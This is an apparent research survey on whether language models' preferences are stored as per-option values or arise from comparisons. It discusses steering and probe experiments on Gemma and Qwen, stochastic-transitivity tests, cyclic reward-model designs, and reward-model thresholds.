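If the two values are separate, the effects of raising one task and lowering the other should also add up. This can be roughly checked with figures Gilg and colleagues report from a version in which Gemma played a cruel character. Steering one task alone changed the chance that Gemma chose it to 71.9% at the top of the steering range and 25.7% at the bottom. Lowering the other task therefore gives the first a 74.3% chance. In log-odds, these two changes are 0.94 and 1.06, which add up to 2.00, or an 88% chance. The measured figure was 94% when the researchers steered both tasks. I would not expect an exact match, since these figures are averages over many pairs.

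Steering can also help to distinguish per-option values from a cyclic preference. The rock-paper-scissors reader described earlier scores a pair by y·x′ − x·y′. If we add c to the first hand's y and subtract c from the second's, the score changes by

c(x + x′)

The push's effect on the first hand is +0.5c when rock faces either of the others and −c when paper faces scissors, so it helps the first hand in some pairings and hurts it in others. If each option has its own value, a push that raises that value helps the option against every rival.

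Gemma's choices follow the second pattern. Steering worked about equally well whether the two tasks were both benign, both harmful or one of each. It also succeeded 99% of the time, so it can't have backfired on many pairs. This is evidence that the preference vector acts like a value, but a strong push along it could also override any cyclic preferences stored in other directions.

Steering hardly worked on Qwen, even though the probe predicted utilities better there than on Gemma. The chance of choosing the favoured task changed by 0.06 at most, compared with 0.94 on Gemma at the same strength. The Qwen test was a pilot with only ten pairs, but pushes up to 40 times as large did not produce a clear effect either. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make a push along one direction less effective.

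The other limit is that Gemma can choose without the preference vector. When Gilg and colleagues removed this direction from the states of every token, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs, compared with 75–96% when they removed random directions. Other directions probably carry the same information. New probes trained after the removal still predicted utilities well on familiar topics, though they did much worse on unseen ones.

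### A value left behind after the steering stops

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) provides a separate causal test. Over 12 turns, a model described visits to two meaningless "zones", with names such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and then chose which one to continue in. The researchers steered the model with a valence vector, which is the difference between a model's average states on passages about good moods and on passages about bad ones, after removing variation also found in neutral text.

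In the main test of hidden states, the model first wrote all the descriptions without steering. The researchers then ran the same text through the model again, steering it only during the turns about one zone and stopping before the choice. The words were therefore identical in every condition, and only the stored results of the model's earlier processing differed.

Positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, and negative steering made it less likely. Stronger steering had a larger effect. When the question asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. Berg and Kaiser found robust effects in five of seven models.

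One of the two exceptions was Gemma-3-27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues steered successfully. Unlike Berg and Kaiser, Gilg and colleagues derived their vector from choices and were still steering the model when it processed the pair of tasks. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, Gemma also tended to avoid zones after any strong steering, whether positive or negative. Their result therefore neither contradicts Gilg's nor confirms it on the same model.

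Berg and Kaiser also tested what the steering had changed. In some conversations, the text described a person named Maya, rather than the model, visiting a zone. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. They conclude that the steered state mainly becomes a value of the zone. That is close to a per-option value, although they created it artificially and the model read about both zones in one conversation.

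An April 2026 Anthropic study may also be relevant. Berg and Kaiser report that it found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predict and influence the model's preferences. Showing that each option has its own value would require measuring or changing the states for one option at a time, since an effect on preferences alone would not show this.

### Where the comparison happens

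When a model chooses between two tasks, it has to combine their values somewhere. Gilg and colleagues looked for the result at the token that ends the user's message, after both tasks. They ran each pair through Gemma in both orders, then copied this token's states from one run into the other. For example, if Gemma preferred a poem to a puzzle, it would choose the second task when the puzzle came first. Copying the states from that run into the run with the poem first could make Gemma choose the second task again, even though the second task was now the puzzle.

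The copied states reversed the choice in 57% of 9,611 runs. Copying one layer at a time rarely changed the choice up to layer 24, changed more than half of the choices at each layer from 28 to 34, and changed almost none at layer 35. Steering the task tokens works best earlier, in layers 17 to 26. This order fits the model first computing a value at each task's tokens and then storing the result of the comparison at the end of the prompt.

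The stored result seems to contain more than the position of the chosen task. In a smaller set of runs, copying reversed 84% of choices when both prompts contained the same tasks, but only 31% when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. Copying still reversed 75% of choices when they changed the labels from A and B to 1 and 2. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

If they are right, each view describes a different set of hidden states. The states for single tasks contain values, and the state at the end of a two-task prompt contains the outcome of a comparison. The second task's tokens can draw on the first task, so the second task's value in a pair may differ from its value alone. But the preference vector came from tasks the model read separately, and it still controlled choices between two tasks.

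### A value can depend on the context

An option can have its own value even if that value changes with context. Gilg and colleagues tested this by prompting the model to play characters, or personas, including an evil one who enjoys cruelty and dislikes constructive tasks.

The researchers took 500 harmful tasks and wrote a benign version of each on the same topic. For every task, they inserted a response that carried it out and read the probe's score at the end of the response. On Gemma without a persona, responses to harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than responses to benign ones. With the evil persona, responses to harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher.

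The text encoder's harmful-minus-benign gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative, so the change of persona in the text did not by itself produce the reversal. But the reversal on this measure occurred only for Gemma and only at the end of the response. When the probe read the task instead, or when the model was Qwen, the evil persona moved the gap closer to zero without changing its sign.

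We can write an option's value as f(c, A), where c is the context and A is the option. Suppose a threatening letter has a value of −3 for the default assistant and 1 for the evil persona, while a birthday card has a value of 2 for the assistant and 0 for the evil persona. The assistant would choose the card and the evil persona would choose the letter. Each option's value doesn't depend on the other option, so these preferences are absolute in the sense defined earlier.

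Probe scores that change with the persona are therefore not evidence for the relational view, though they do count against the idea that a model has one permanent value for each task.

The personas seem to share some of the same representation. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's, yet a probe trained only on the assistant and applied to the evil persona's states gave predictions that correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities, which is weak but in the right direction. Across seven personas, including the assistant, a probe trained on one always predicted another's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did.

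How much the personas share is less certain. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for the same evil character, with a probe that read a neighbouring token and layer. The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared across personas", but the latest version says only that some preference information transfers. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, probes hardly transferred, with correlations of −0.10 from the assistant to the sadist and 0.05 in the other direction.

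### What the fitted utilities leave out

Researchers in these studies first summarised a model's choices with one utility per option, then trained the probe to predict those utilities. The summary removes any cyclic part of the choices, so the high correlations do not show that the choices consist only of per-option values.

For example, if three tasks form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, their best-fitting utilities can all be equal. A probe that gives them equal scores would match these utilities perfectly but fail to predict any choice among them. If the other tasks in the dataset have a clear order, the overall correlation could still be close to 1.

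Pair accuracy shows some of what the correlation misses. In the earlier report, the fitted utilities agreed with only about 87% of Gemma's choices, so the probe's 77% was about ten points below what the utilities achieved. The roughly 13% of choices that the utilities missed could come from random variation, a preference for whichever task came first, too few comparisons per task, or cyclic preferences. Whether a single scale can account for a model's choices is a separate question from whether a probe can read that scale.

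The steering experiments do not have the same problem, because they measured actual choices. But the strongest steering made Gemma choose the favoured task almost every time, whatever it would otherwise have preferred. The experiments therefore show that changing an option's value can decide a choice, but they do not show that differences in value explain all of the model's ordinary choices.

A more direct test would be to train a per-option network and a pair reader on the choices themselves. Kirin compared such readers on human preferences, but with only one pair per prompt. Here, each task could be compared with many of the same alternatives, so if a pair reader predicted choices that the utilities consistently got wrong, that would be much better evidence that preference depends partly on the comparison.

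## Preferences that no single score can reproduce

Random variation might explain the choices that Gemma's fitted utilities missed, or Gemma might have preferences that no single scale can reproduce. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random variation around one scale could account for the choices of seven open-weight models and concluded that it could not. This result is the strongest remaining evidence that part of a model's preference lies in the comparison, although a model can also make choices that no single scale can reproduce by using values it stores for each item separately.

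### Strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices come from one score per item plus fresh random noise, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The gap between A's score and C's is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger gap never lowers the chance of winning. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity. Whenever p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2,

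p(A, C) ≥ max(p(A, B), p(B, C))

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the condition, as does any other model that turns score differences into probabilities with a single increasing function. A violation is therefore evidence against all of these models.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes two weaker conditions. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, which is 70% in the example. Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least 50%. An overall ordering is impossible only if this weak condition fails.

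If the model chose A over C 60% of the time, it would violate the strong and moderate conditions, but the ranking A, B, C would still predict which item it chose more often in each pair. If it chose A over C only 40% of the time, its preferences would form a cycle. So when preferences violate the strong condition, one score per item may still predict which item the model prefers in each pair, but it cannot reproduce how strongly the model prefers it.

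### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues gave each model four tasks with 50 items each and had it compare all 1,225 pairs in each task. Two tasks had right answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two called for judgment. The model picked the funnier of two jokes in one and, in the other, which of two people a runaway car should hit, a task based on the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars. The model compared each pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

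Measured choice rates would sometimes violate the strong condition by chance, even if the true rates satisfied it. To allow for this, the researchers compared the violations with what chance would produce:

1. They ranked the items by average win rate.
2. For every three items in that order, they recorded how far p(A, C) fell short of the larger of the other two probabilities. Rates of 70%, 80% and 60% give a shortfall of 20 points.
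3. They fitted a curve that gives the chance of winning from the difference between two items' average win rates and never falls as that difference grows.
4. They simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve, with the same number of comparisons as the real one, and computed the average shortfall in each.

The real shortfall was larger than chance would produce for nearly every combination of model and task. The researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and presentation order, so that mixing different prompts could not create the violations. The excess remained in every case, but its size varied widely, with a typical value of 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

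Some of the violations are cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the main test measures violations of the strong condition, so it does not show how common such cycles are.

The option labels could also have caused some of the violations. Each option had a random letter as its label, and in the algorithm that Chawla and colleagues give, a pair keeps the same two letters across all wordings and orders. If a model tends to pick B over Q, the item labelled B gets the same advantage in every comparison of that pair. This would appear as a violation because the advantage is specific to the pair and doesn't average out. Drawing new letters for each comparison would remove it, but holding the wording and order fixed does not.

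### One ordering or several

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent orderings and uses a different one on different occasions. In their mixture model, each comparison uses one of up to five orderings, picked at random with fixed weights. Ordering k has weight π and its own score s for each item. With probability α, the model ignores the scores and flips a coin. The chance of choosing A over B is then

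P = Σ π_k [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) σ(s_k(A) − s_k(B))]

where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over the orderings. To summarise the result, they compute an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k). Two orderings with equal weights give 2, weights of 90% and 10% give 1.38, and a single ordering gives 1.

The effective number was above 1 in 20 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and reached 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine. Four of the 28 fits had convergence problems. The researchers also hid all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most combinations, the mixture predicted the hidden comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives tasks.

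On factual questions, the extra orderings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st of the 50 cities in its main ordering, but third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. On the Moral Machine, the orderings can look more like differences in values. Human answers, pooled from many people, gave an effective number of 2.57. The most common human ordering protected children and pregnant women, while another protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, similar to the most common human one.

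A single ordering was enough in eight combinations, but the test still found excess violations in all eight. The table shows the median excess shortfall across wordings and orders.

| Model | Task | Excess shortfall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Half-lives | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Half-lives | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Moral Machine | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Half-lives | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Jokes | 2.8 |
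| Gemma 3 12B | City populations | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Jokes | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | City populations | 1.1 |

These two results conflict. A single ordering with coin-flip noise satisfies the strong condition exactly, so if it fully described a model's choices, violations would occur only by chance. The number of orderings also doesn't track the size of the violations. On city populations, the excess was 2.4 points for Gemma 3 12B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, even though the mixture had one ordering for Gemma and about three for DeepSeek. Something other than a mix of orderings must therefore contribute to the violations or to the test's estimate of them.

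A model may give arbitrary but stable answers. For example, it might pick the same one of two isotopes every time without any information about either. If it did this for every pair, with no connection between its answers, a quarter of triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three comparisons are cyclic. The letter labels could have a similar effect. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from noise correlated across comparisons.

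The test is also approximate, because its curve treats equal differences in average win rate as equal differences in score. This is inaccurate for items that almost always win or lose.

### Cycles from values stored one at a time

Even a genuine cycle does not show that a model stores preference as a relation between items. Chawla and colleagues say the models behave as if they had several orderings, each of which gives every item its own score. They make no claim about the mechanism.

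Two orderings are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses scores of 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C on 40% of occasions, and scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C on the other 60%. It then has strong preferences on the less common occasions and mild, opposite ones on the more common occasions. Its overall choice rates are

- A over B: 0.4 × 0.993 + 0.6 × 0.269 = 0.56
- B over C: 0.4 × 0.993 + 0.6 × 0.269 = 0.56
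- C over A: 0.4 × 0.00005 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 0.53

The strong ordering determines the preference between neighbouring items. Between A and C, its preference can hardly get any stronger, while the mild ordering's preference grows from 23 to 38 points away from 50%, so the mild ordering determines the result. No single score per item can reproduce this cycle, even though each value that produces it belongs to one item.

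A model with only one set of values can also produce cycles if it weights those values differently for different pairs. Huang and colleagues created test data this way from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They looked for three responses where A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third, then judged each pair only on its respective quality. Each rating describes a single response, and the cycle appears only because the deciding quality changes from pair to pair.

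One could test for switching between orderings by having a model make all three comparisons in one conversation. If it keeps to the same ordering, the cycles should disappear within each conversation, even if they remain in the averages. If it instead changes which qualities matter from pair to pair, the cycles should persist within conversations.

### Reward models that can represent cycles

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model can represent cycles while processing each response separately. It computes a short vector from the language model's final hidden state for each response, then combines two vectors with the kind of sign-flipping product used in the rock-paper-scissors example. When the vectors contain several pairs of numbers, the model weights each pair's product according to the prompt and adds the results. With vectors of 2K numbers, it can reproduce any pattern of pair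 scores among K responses. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores are a special case.

The model's advantage is much smaller on ordinary preference data than on the deliberately cyclic datasets described earlier. An early version of the same paper, *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reported a lead over Bradley–Terry of up to 5.6% on the RewardBench benchmark. The later version's abstract omits the figure and states only that the model consistently does better.

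Huang and colleagues found that, with vectors of two numbers, this design cannot represent three responses in a cycle together with a fourth that beats them all. The vectors in a cycle surround the origin, but a response can beat only vectors on one side of a line through the origin. Vectors with more numbers can handle some of these cases, but for any fixed size there is a cycle that the design cannot represent together with a response that beats every member.

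Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score r to the product, which they write as c(A, B):

pair score = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B)

An overall winner can then have a high r, whatever happens among the other responses.

The test used UltraFeedback examples with one dominant response and three others in a cycle. The hybrid and the General Preference Model both first learned to recognise the dominant response, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%. Three of the six pairs contain that response, so a model that gets those right and guesses on the rest scores 75%. The models then learned the cycle and moved towards 100%, except for the General Preference Model with two-number vectors, which never learned it. The hybrid recognised the dominant response sooner and ended with higher accuracy than the General Preference Model with four-number vectors.

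To test the designs on ordinary data, Huang and colleagues trained all three on 80,000 preference pairs and evaluated them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually must pick the best of four responses. The table shows each design's average accuracy with two underlying language models.

| Design | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one score | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, two numbers | 55.32% | 70.08% |
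| General Preference Model, four numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, one score plus two numbers | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, one score plus four numbers | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The General Preference Model performs about as well as Bradley–Terry, and the best hybrid beats Bradley–Terry by 1.7 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. Representing cycles improves results by tens of points on data that researchers built to contain them, so nearly all of the demonstrated benefit is on such data.

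Even the hybrid's small gain on RewardBench 2 is not evidence of cyclic preferences. A single score could in principle get every question right by ranking the best response highest, so the hybrid's lead must come from learning a better ranking from its training data. The lead is also about as large as the effect of minor design changes. Removing individual components from the hybrid changed its average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, and the highest Llama result, 71.25%, came from a version without one of the hybrid's intended constraints.

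The part of the hybrid meant to be cyclic can also contribute to an ordinary ranking. The product is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In the Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which is large for vectors of length 1. A response's average product against the other responses is then usually not zero and acts as an additional score for that response.

Huang and colleagues' chatbot did better when they trained it with the hybrid than with Bradley–Terry. With Gemma 2B as the underlying preference model, it won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, against 40.9%. But they also used a new training procedure with the hybrid, so the preference model does not account for the whole difference.

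### Richer representations and disagreement

A more detailed representation of responses can expose preferences that no single score fits. Dong and colleagues analyse this using excess loss, which is how much worse a reward model predicts people's choices than a predictor that knows the true probability for every pair. They prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

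Agreement cost comes from preferences that can be read from the representation but cannot be reproduced by giving each response a single score. It is separate from embedding loss, which occurs when the representation discards differences between responses.

In the paper's example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Suppose the representation cannot distinguish A from C. People prefer A to B two-thirds of the time and C to B one-third of the time, which averages to one-half, so the best score predicts 50% for every pair. Its excess loss is about 0.057 per pair, all of it embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three responses, the best score still predicts 50% for every pair because the cycle is symmetrical. The excess loss is the same, but all of it is now agreement cost.

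The richer representation raises the agreement cost here but leaves the total unchanged. More generally, adding detail cannot raise the lowest achievable total if the representation keeps every distinction it already made, because every score that was possible before is still possible.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the agreement cost, assuming a mild bound on the size of the score differences. The limit is proportional to the average squared cycle sum, with less weight on triples that include a very lopsided preference.

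They tested the split on three collections of human preferences:

- Jester, in which people rate jokes
- Sushi, in which people rank types of sushi
- MT-Bench, in which people compare chatbot responses in conversations with several turns

They represented the items with pretrained sentence encoders and varied the number of dimensions. On all three datasets, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A perfectly fitted score would not get worse if a representation gained new distinctions without losing any, so any rise in the total after its lowest point must come from imperfect fitting or from steps that lost some earlier distinctions.

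These experiments show that pooled human preferences do not fit one score perfectly, but not that each person's preferences are relational. In Jester, each person rated every joke separately, and in Sushi, each person supplied a ranking. Ratings and rankings cannot contain cycles, so any cycles in these two datasets come from combining different people's preferences. The agreement cost can also be positive without a cycle, when the pooled preferences have a consistent order but their strengths do not add up.

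### Judging options alone or together

Another way a comparison could matter is by changing the value that a model gives each option. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested this by asking models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted the ratings with curves of the form

rating = β × amount^ρ

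An exponent ρ of 1 gives a straight line, while a smaller exponent means each extra pound adds less to the rating than the one before. When nine chat models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, all nine gave strongly curved ratings.

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the outcomes while other amounts were visible. A second version of the experiment replaced the gambles with percentage changes in a stock's price. The table shows the ranges of fitted exponents.

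| How the models rated outcomes | Gambling | Stock trading |
|---|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

In the gambling version, doubling an amount raised its rating by only 12–15% when the models saw each amount alone, but by 83–97% when they rated all the amounts together. Rating them together also required the models to answer with one long list, which might itself encourage them to spread out their ratings. But the list format is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the ratings also became more linear in the amount when the models answered one at a time and could see their earlier ratings.

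Straightening the curve can change choices that involve risk, although a larger win still rates above a smaller one. Suppose a model chooses between a certain £5 and a 50% chance of £12, and weights each value by its probability. With an exponent of 0.18, the certain £5 is worth 1.34 and the gamble 0.78, so the model should take the £5. With an exponent of 0.95, the values are 4.61 and 5.30, so it should gamble.

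The models' choices were closer to the straight-line ratings. Five of the nine chat models, including GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher. This fits the idea that comparing outcomes changes how a model values them, since a model making a choice always sees at least two outcomes. However, the models' ratings did not reliably predict their choices better than the amounts of money did.

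Marks and Vollberg suggest that models construct a valuation when asked instead of retrieving a fixed one. Alternatively, the models might have stable values but use the rating scale differently depending on which amounts they have seen. When a model has seen only a £5 win, it has no information about whether the other amounts are pennies or thousands of pounds, so a rating of +40 may be reasonable. Once it has seen a £12 win, there is a reason to leave room at the top of the scale.

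Hidden states could help separate these explanations, but Marks and Vollberg did not examine them. A researcher could train a probe on outcomes that a model reads in isolation, then apply it to the same £5 win after a list of other amounts. If the probe's score stayed the same while the rating changed, the other amounts would probably affect only how the model uses the scale. If the score changed too, the value in the hidden state would depend on the other amounts.

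## What the answer means for reward models

If preference is a property of each response, a reward model can in principle score responses one at a time without losing anything. If part of preference exists only in the comparison, such a model has an error that more data cannot remove. A model that reads both responses together can avoid that error, but it takes more compute to run, and its measured advantage on language data is about two percentage points or less.

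### What each view predicts

A reward model's scalar head turns a hidden state into one number. If each response has a value of its own, a flexible enough model with a scalar head and enough training data can predict preferences as well as any model that takes both responses as input. Noisy labels would still cause errors, but they limit both models equally.

Kirin's per-response network gained 4 points over a linear probe, which suggests that a flexible reward head matters most when the language model stays frozen. Training the whole language model reduces the need for flexibility, because training can rearrange the hidden states to suit the head.

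Suppose that 10% of comparisons belong to three-way cycles. A reward model that gives each response a single score can get at most two-thirds of those right, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 96.7%, even with perfect labels and unlimited training data.

This gap in accuracy can overstate the harm of using single scores when the goal is to pick one response. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response loses to another, so a joint reader cannot find a best one either. If a fourth response beats all three, a single score can still rank it first. Reinforcement learning also usually needs one reward per response, so developers who use a joint reader for it have to reduce its comparisons to one number, such as the share of rivals each response beats.

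### Why a trained reward model is not evidence about the base model

A reward model's architecture produces one number per response, even when the preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. Its scores therefore do not show that the underlying language model stored a value for each response. Training the reward model also usually changes the language model's weights, so the hidden states may carry a value afterwards that they did not carry before.

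The same problem affects probes on a reward model's hidden states. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, a set of six such tests for language reward models. Each test trains a linear classifier on a frozen reward model's final-layer state at the last token, for one response at a time, to predict a grade that people gave that response. The grades cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with about 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples each.

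In the easier version, with two grades per quality, a reward model that Wang and colleagues built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.2%. The highest average in their main comparison, 79.6%, came from a version of the General Preference Model, which can represent preference cycles. Qualities of single responses are therefore easy to read even from a model that does not reduce preference to one score. The models were trained on different data, so the result does not show that this design causes the better representation.

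MRMBench cannot show what was in the hidden states before preference training, because even its baselines are trained reward models. A head trained on a frozen base model gives better evidence, since preference training has not altered the states. The head's success shows that scoring each response separately works to some extent. Measuring what those scores miss requires training a predictor that takes both responses' states together, using the same frozen model.

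### Three designs

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta developed AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's developers used all three of the main reward-model designs:

- A scalar head trained on pairs computes a score r(x, y) from one run on conversation x and response y, and learns from the Bradley–Terry loss.
- A head trained on absolute labels also reads one response at a time, but each label t describes that response alone. Meta's versions predict, for example, whether the user will reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. If u(x, y) is the head's output, training lowers −[t log σ(u) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(u))], where σ is the logistic function and t is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.
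- A joint reader takes both responses in one run and computes s(x, A, B). The chance that A is better is σ(s).

| Design | Runs for n candidates | Runs for 16 | Does order matter? | Are scores comparable across prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, trained on pairs | n | 16 | No | Not from training within prompts |
| Head trained on absolute labels | n | 16 | No | As far as the labels are |
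| Joint reader, every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 120 | Yes | No, each score describes one pair |
| Joint reader, both orders | n(n − 1) | 240 | Averages out | No, each score describes one pair |

Each joint run is also longer, because it contains two responses. A knockout tournament would find a winner among 16 candidates with only 15 comparisons, or 30 runs if each pair is run in both orders. But if the preferences among candidates form a cycle, the winner may depend on which candidates are paired first.

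It takes less compute to process each candidate separately and compare the resulting states afterwards. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for generated driving videos. A frozen image model turns each picture of a vehicle into a vector, and a small network compares two vectors in both orders, as Kirin's pair reader does, so order cannot affect the result. For 16 candidates, the large model runs 16 times, and only the small network makes the 120 comparisons.

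### One threshold for many prompts

Training on pairs leaves the prompt offset undetermined, which becomes a problem when developers apply one cut-off to every prompt. Meta does this when collecting training examples. For each prompt, a model writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and the top response enters the training set if its score reaches the cut-off.

Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

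| Prompt | Response | Good enough to train on? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a pun | Weak pun | No | 1.4 |
| Request for a pun | No pun at all | No | 0.9 |
| Next scene of a long role-play | Vivid scene | Yes | 0.6 |
| Next scene of a long role-play | Flat scene | No | −0.2 |

The scores rank both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 1.0 keeps the weak pun and discards the vivid scene. No threshold would keep the scene and discard the pun, because the pun has the higher score.

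Subtracting each prompt's average score would remove the offset. The puns would score 0.25 and −0.25, and the scenes 0.4 and −0.4. But these centred scores measure only how a response compares with the other responses to its prompt, so two brilliant puns could get the same scores as the two bad ones.

Nie and colleagues found an offset of this kind in their reward model, which gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations. When they looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. They switched to choosing prompts with high variance in their responses' scores, which a prompt offset does not affect.

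Reinforcement learning often avoids the problem because it compares responses within a prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes each response's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other responses to that prompt. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 become 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and adding 10 to all three original rewards would not change these results.

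Absolute labels can make a common threshold meaningful, but only if they mean the same thing for every prompt. A predicted 30% chance of a thumbs-up is the same forecast in any conversation, but it may not indicate the same quality. Nie and colleagues found that the share of positive signals varied between types of conversation, so a model could predict the signal by recognising the type. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

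Training can also compare responses across prompts. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, train a head to prefer true image captions to altered ones. Each batch contains eight pairs, and the loss compares every true caption with every altered one. Of these 64 comparisons, 56 involve different images, so the offsets no longer cancel. This suits their data because a true caption should score higher than an altered caption of any image. The method would be a poor fit for most human preference data, where the winner of one pair can be worse than the loser of another.

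Training on pairs can also distort the size of the scores. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, trained a model that writes criteria for judging an image and then scores it. When they rewarded the model for larger gaps between preferred and rejected images, preferred scores kept rising and rejected scores kept falling, even for pairs the model already ranked correctly. A high score could then indicate little more than an image's tendency to win its pairs. Their alternative gives no further reward once the gap exceeds a set margin.

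### Small heads on frozen states

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a small reward model on top of a frozen language model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. The researchers picked 128 directions that were active more often for preferred responses and 128 that were active more often for rejected ones. They then measured each response's last-token state along these 256 directions and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score.

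SparseRM reached 90% to 94% accuracy on three datasets about safety and truthfulness, with Gemma-2-9B-it as the frozen model and about 1,000 training pairs per dataset. It has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for the fine-tuned reward models it was tested against. A small network on the full hidden state did just as well, so the sparse autoencoder was not responsible for the accuracy.

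The choice of training loss made a larger difference:

| Training loss | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute labels, preferred or rejected | 85.7% | 83.1% | 86.3% |
| Bradley–Terry loss on pairs | 94.0% | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| Margin loss on pairs | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |

All three versions score each response separately, so the gain of 5 to 8 points from the Bradley–Terry loss cannot come from relational preference. The gain is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that training on differences can improve a per-response scorer. This comparison assumes that every figure is accuracy on pairs. If the first row measured accuracy on single responses instead, some of the gap would come from the difference in measures.

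SparseRM's accuracy is far above the about 65% that Kirin's networks reached on HH-RLHF, probably because differences in safety and truthfulness are clearer than differences in general helpfulness. Its results show that a small per-response head can work well on language. But the study did not test a pair reader on the same states, so it does not measure what is lost by scoring responses separately.

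Li and colleagues tested even simpler heads on images. Each is a linear head on a frozen Qwen3-VL model, which reads both images and text. The head averages the response tokens' states at one intermediate layer, and the smallest version has only 2,048 weights. They made the training data by automatically altering captions from the web, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the head ranked 72.4% of pairs correctly on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o, a much older model that judged the responses directly, ranked 65.8% correctly.

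### When better accuracy does not mean better choices

Preference benchmarks test whether a scorer ranks pairs correctly, but developers often want it to pick the best of N responses from their own model. Li and colleagues found that accuracy at ranking pairs did not predict success at picking the best response. They had a model write 16 responses to each of 2,500 prompts and used different heads to pick one. On a set of hard questions about images, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model beat the head on the 8-billion-parameter model by 3.6 points, although the larger model's head had higher benchmark accuracy.

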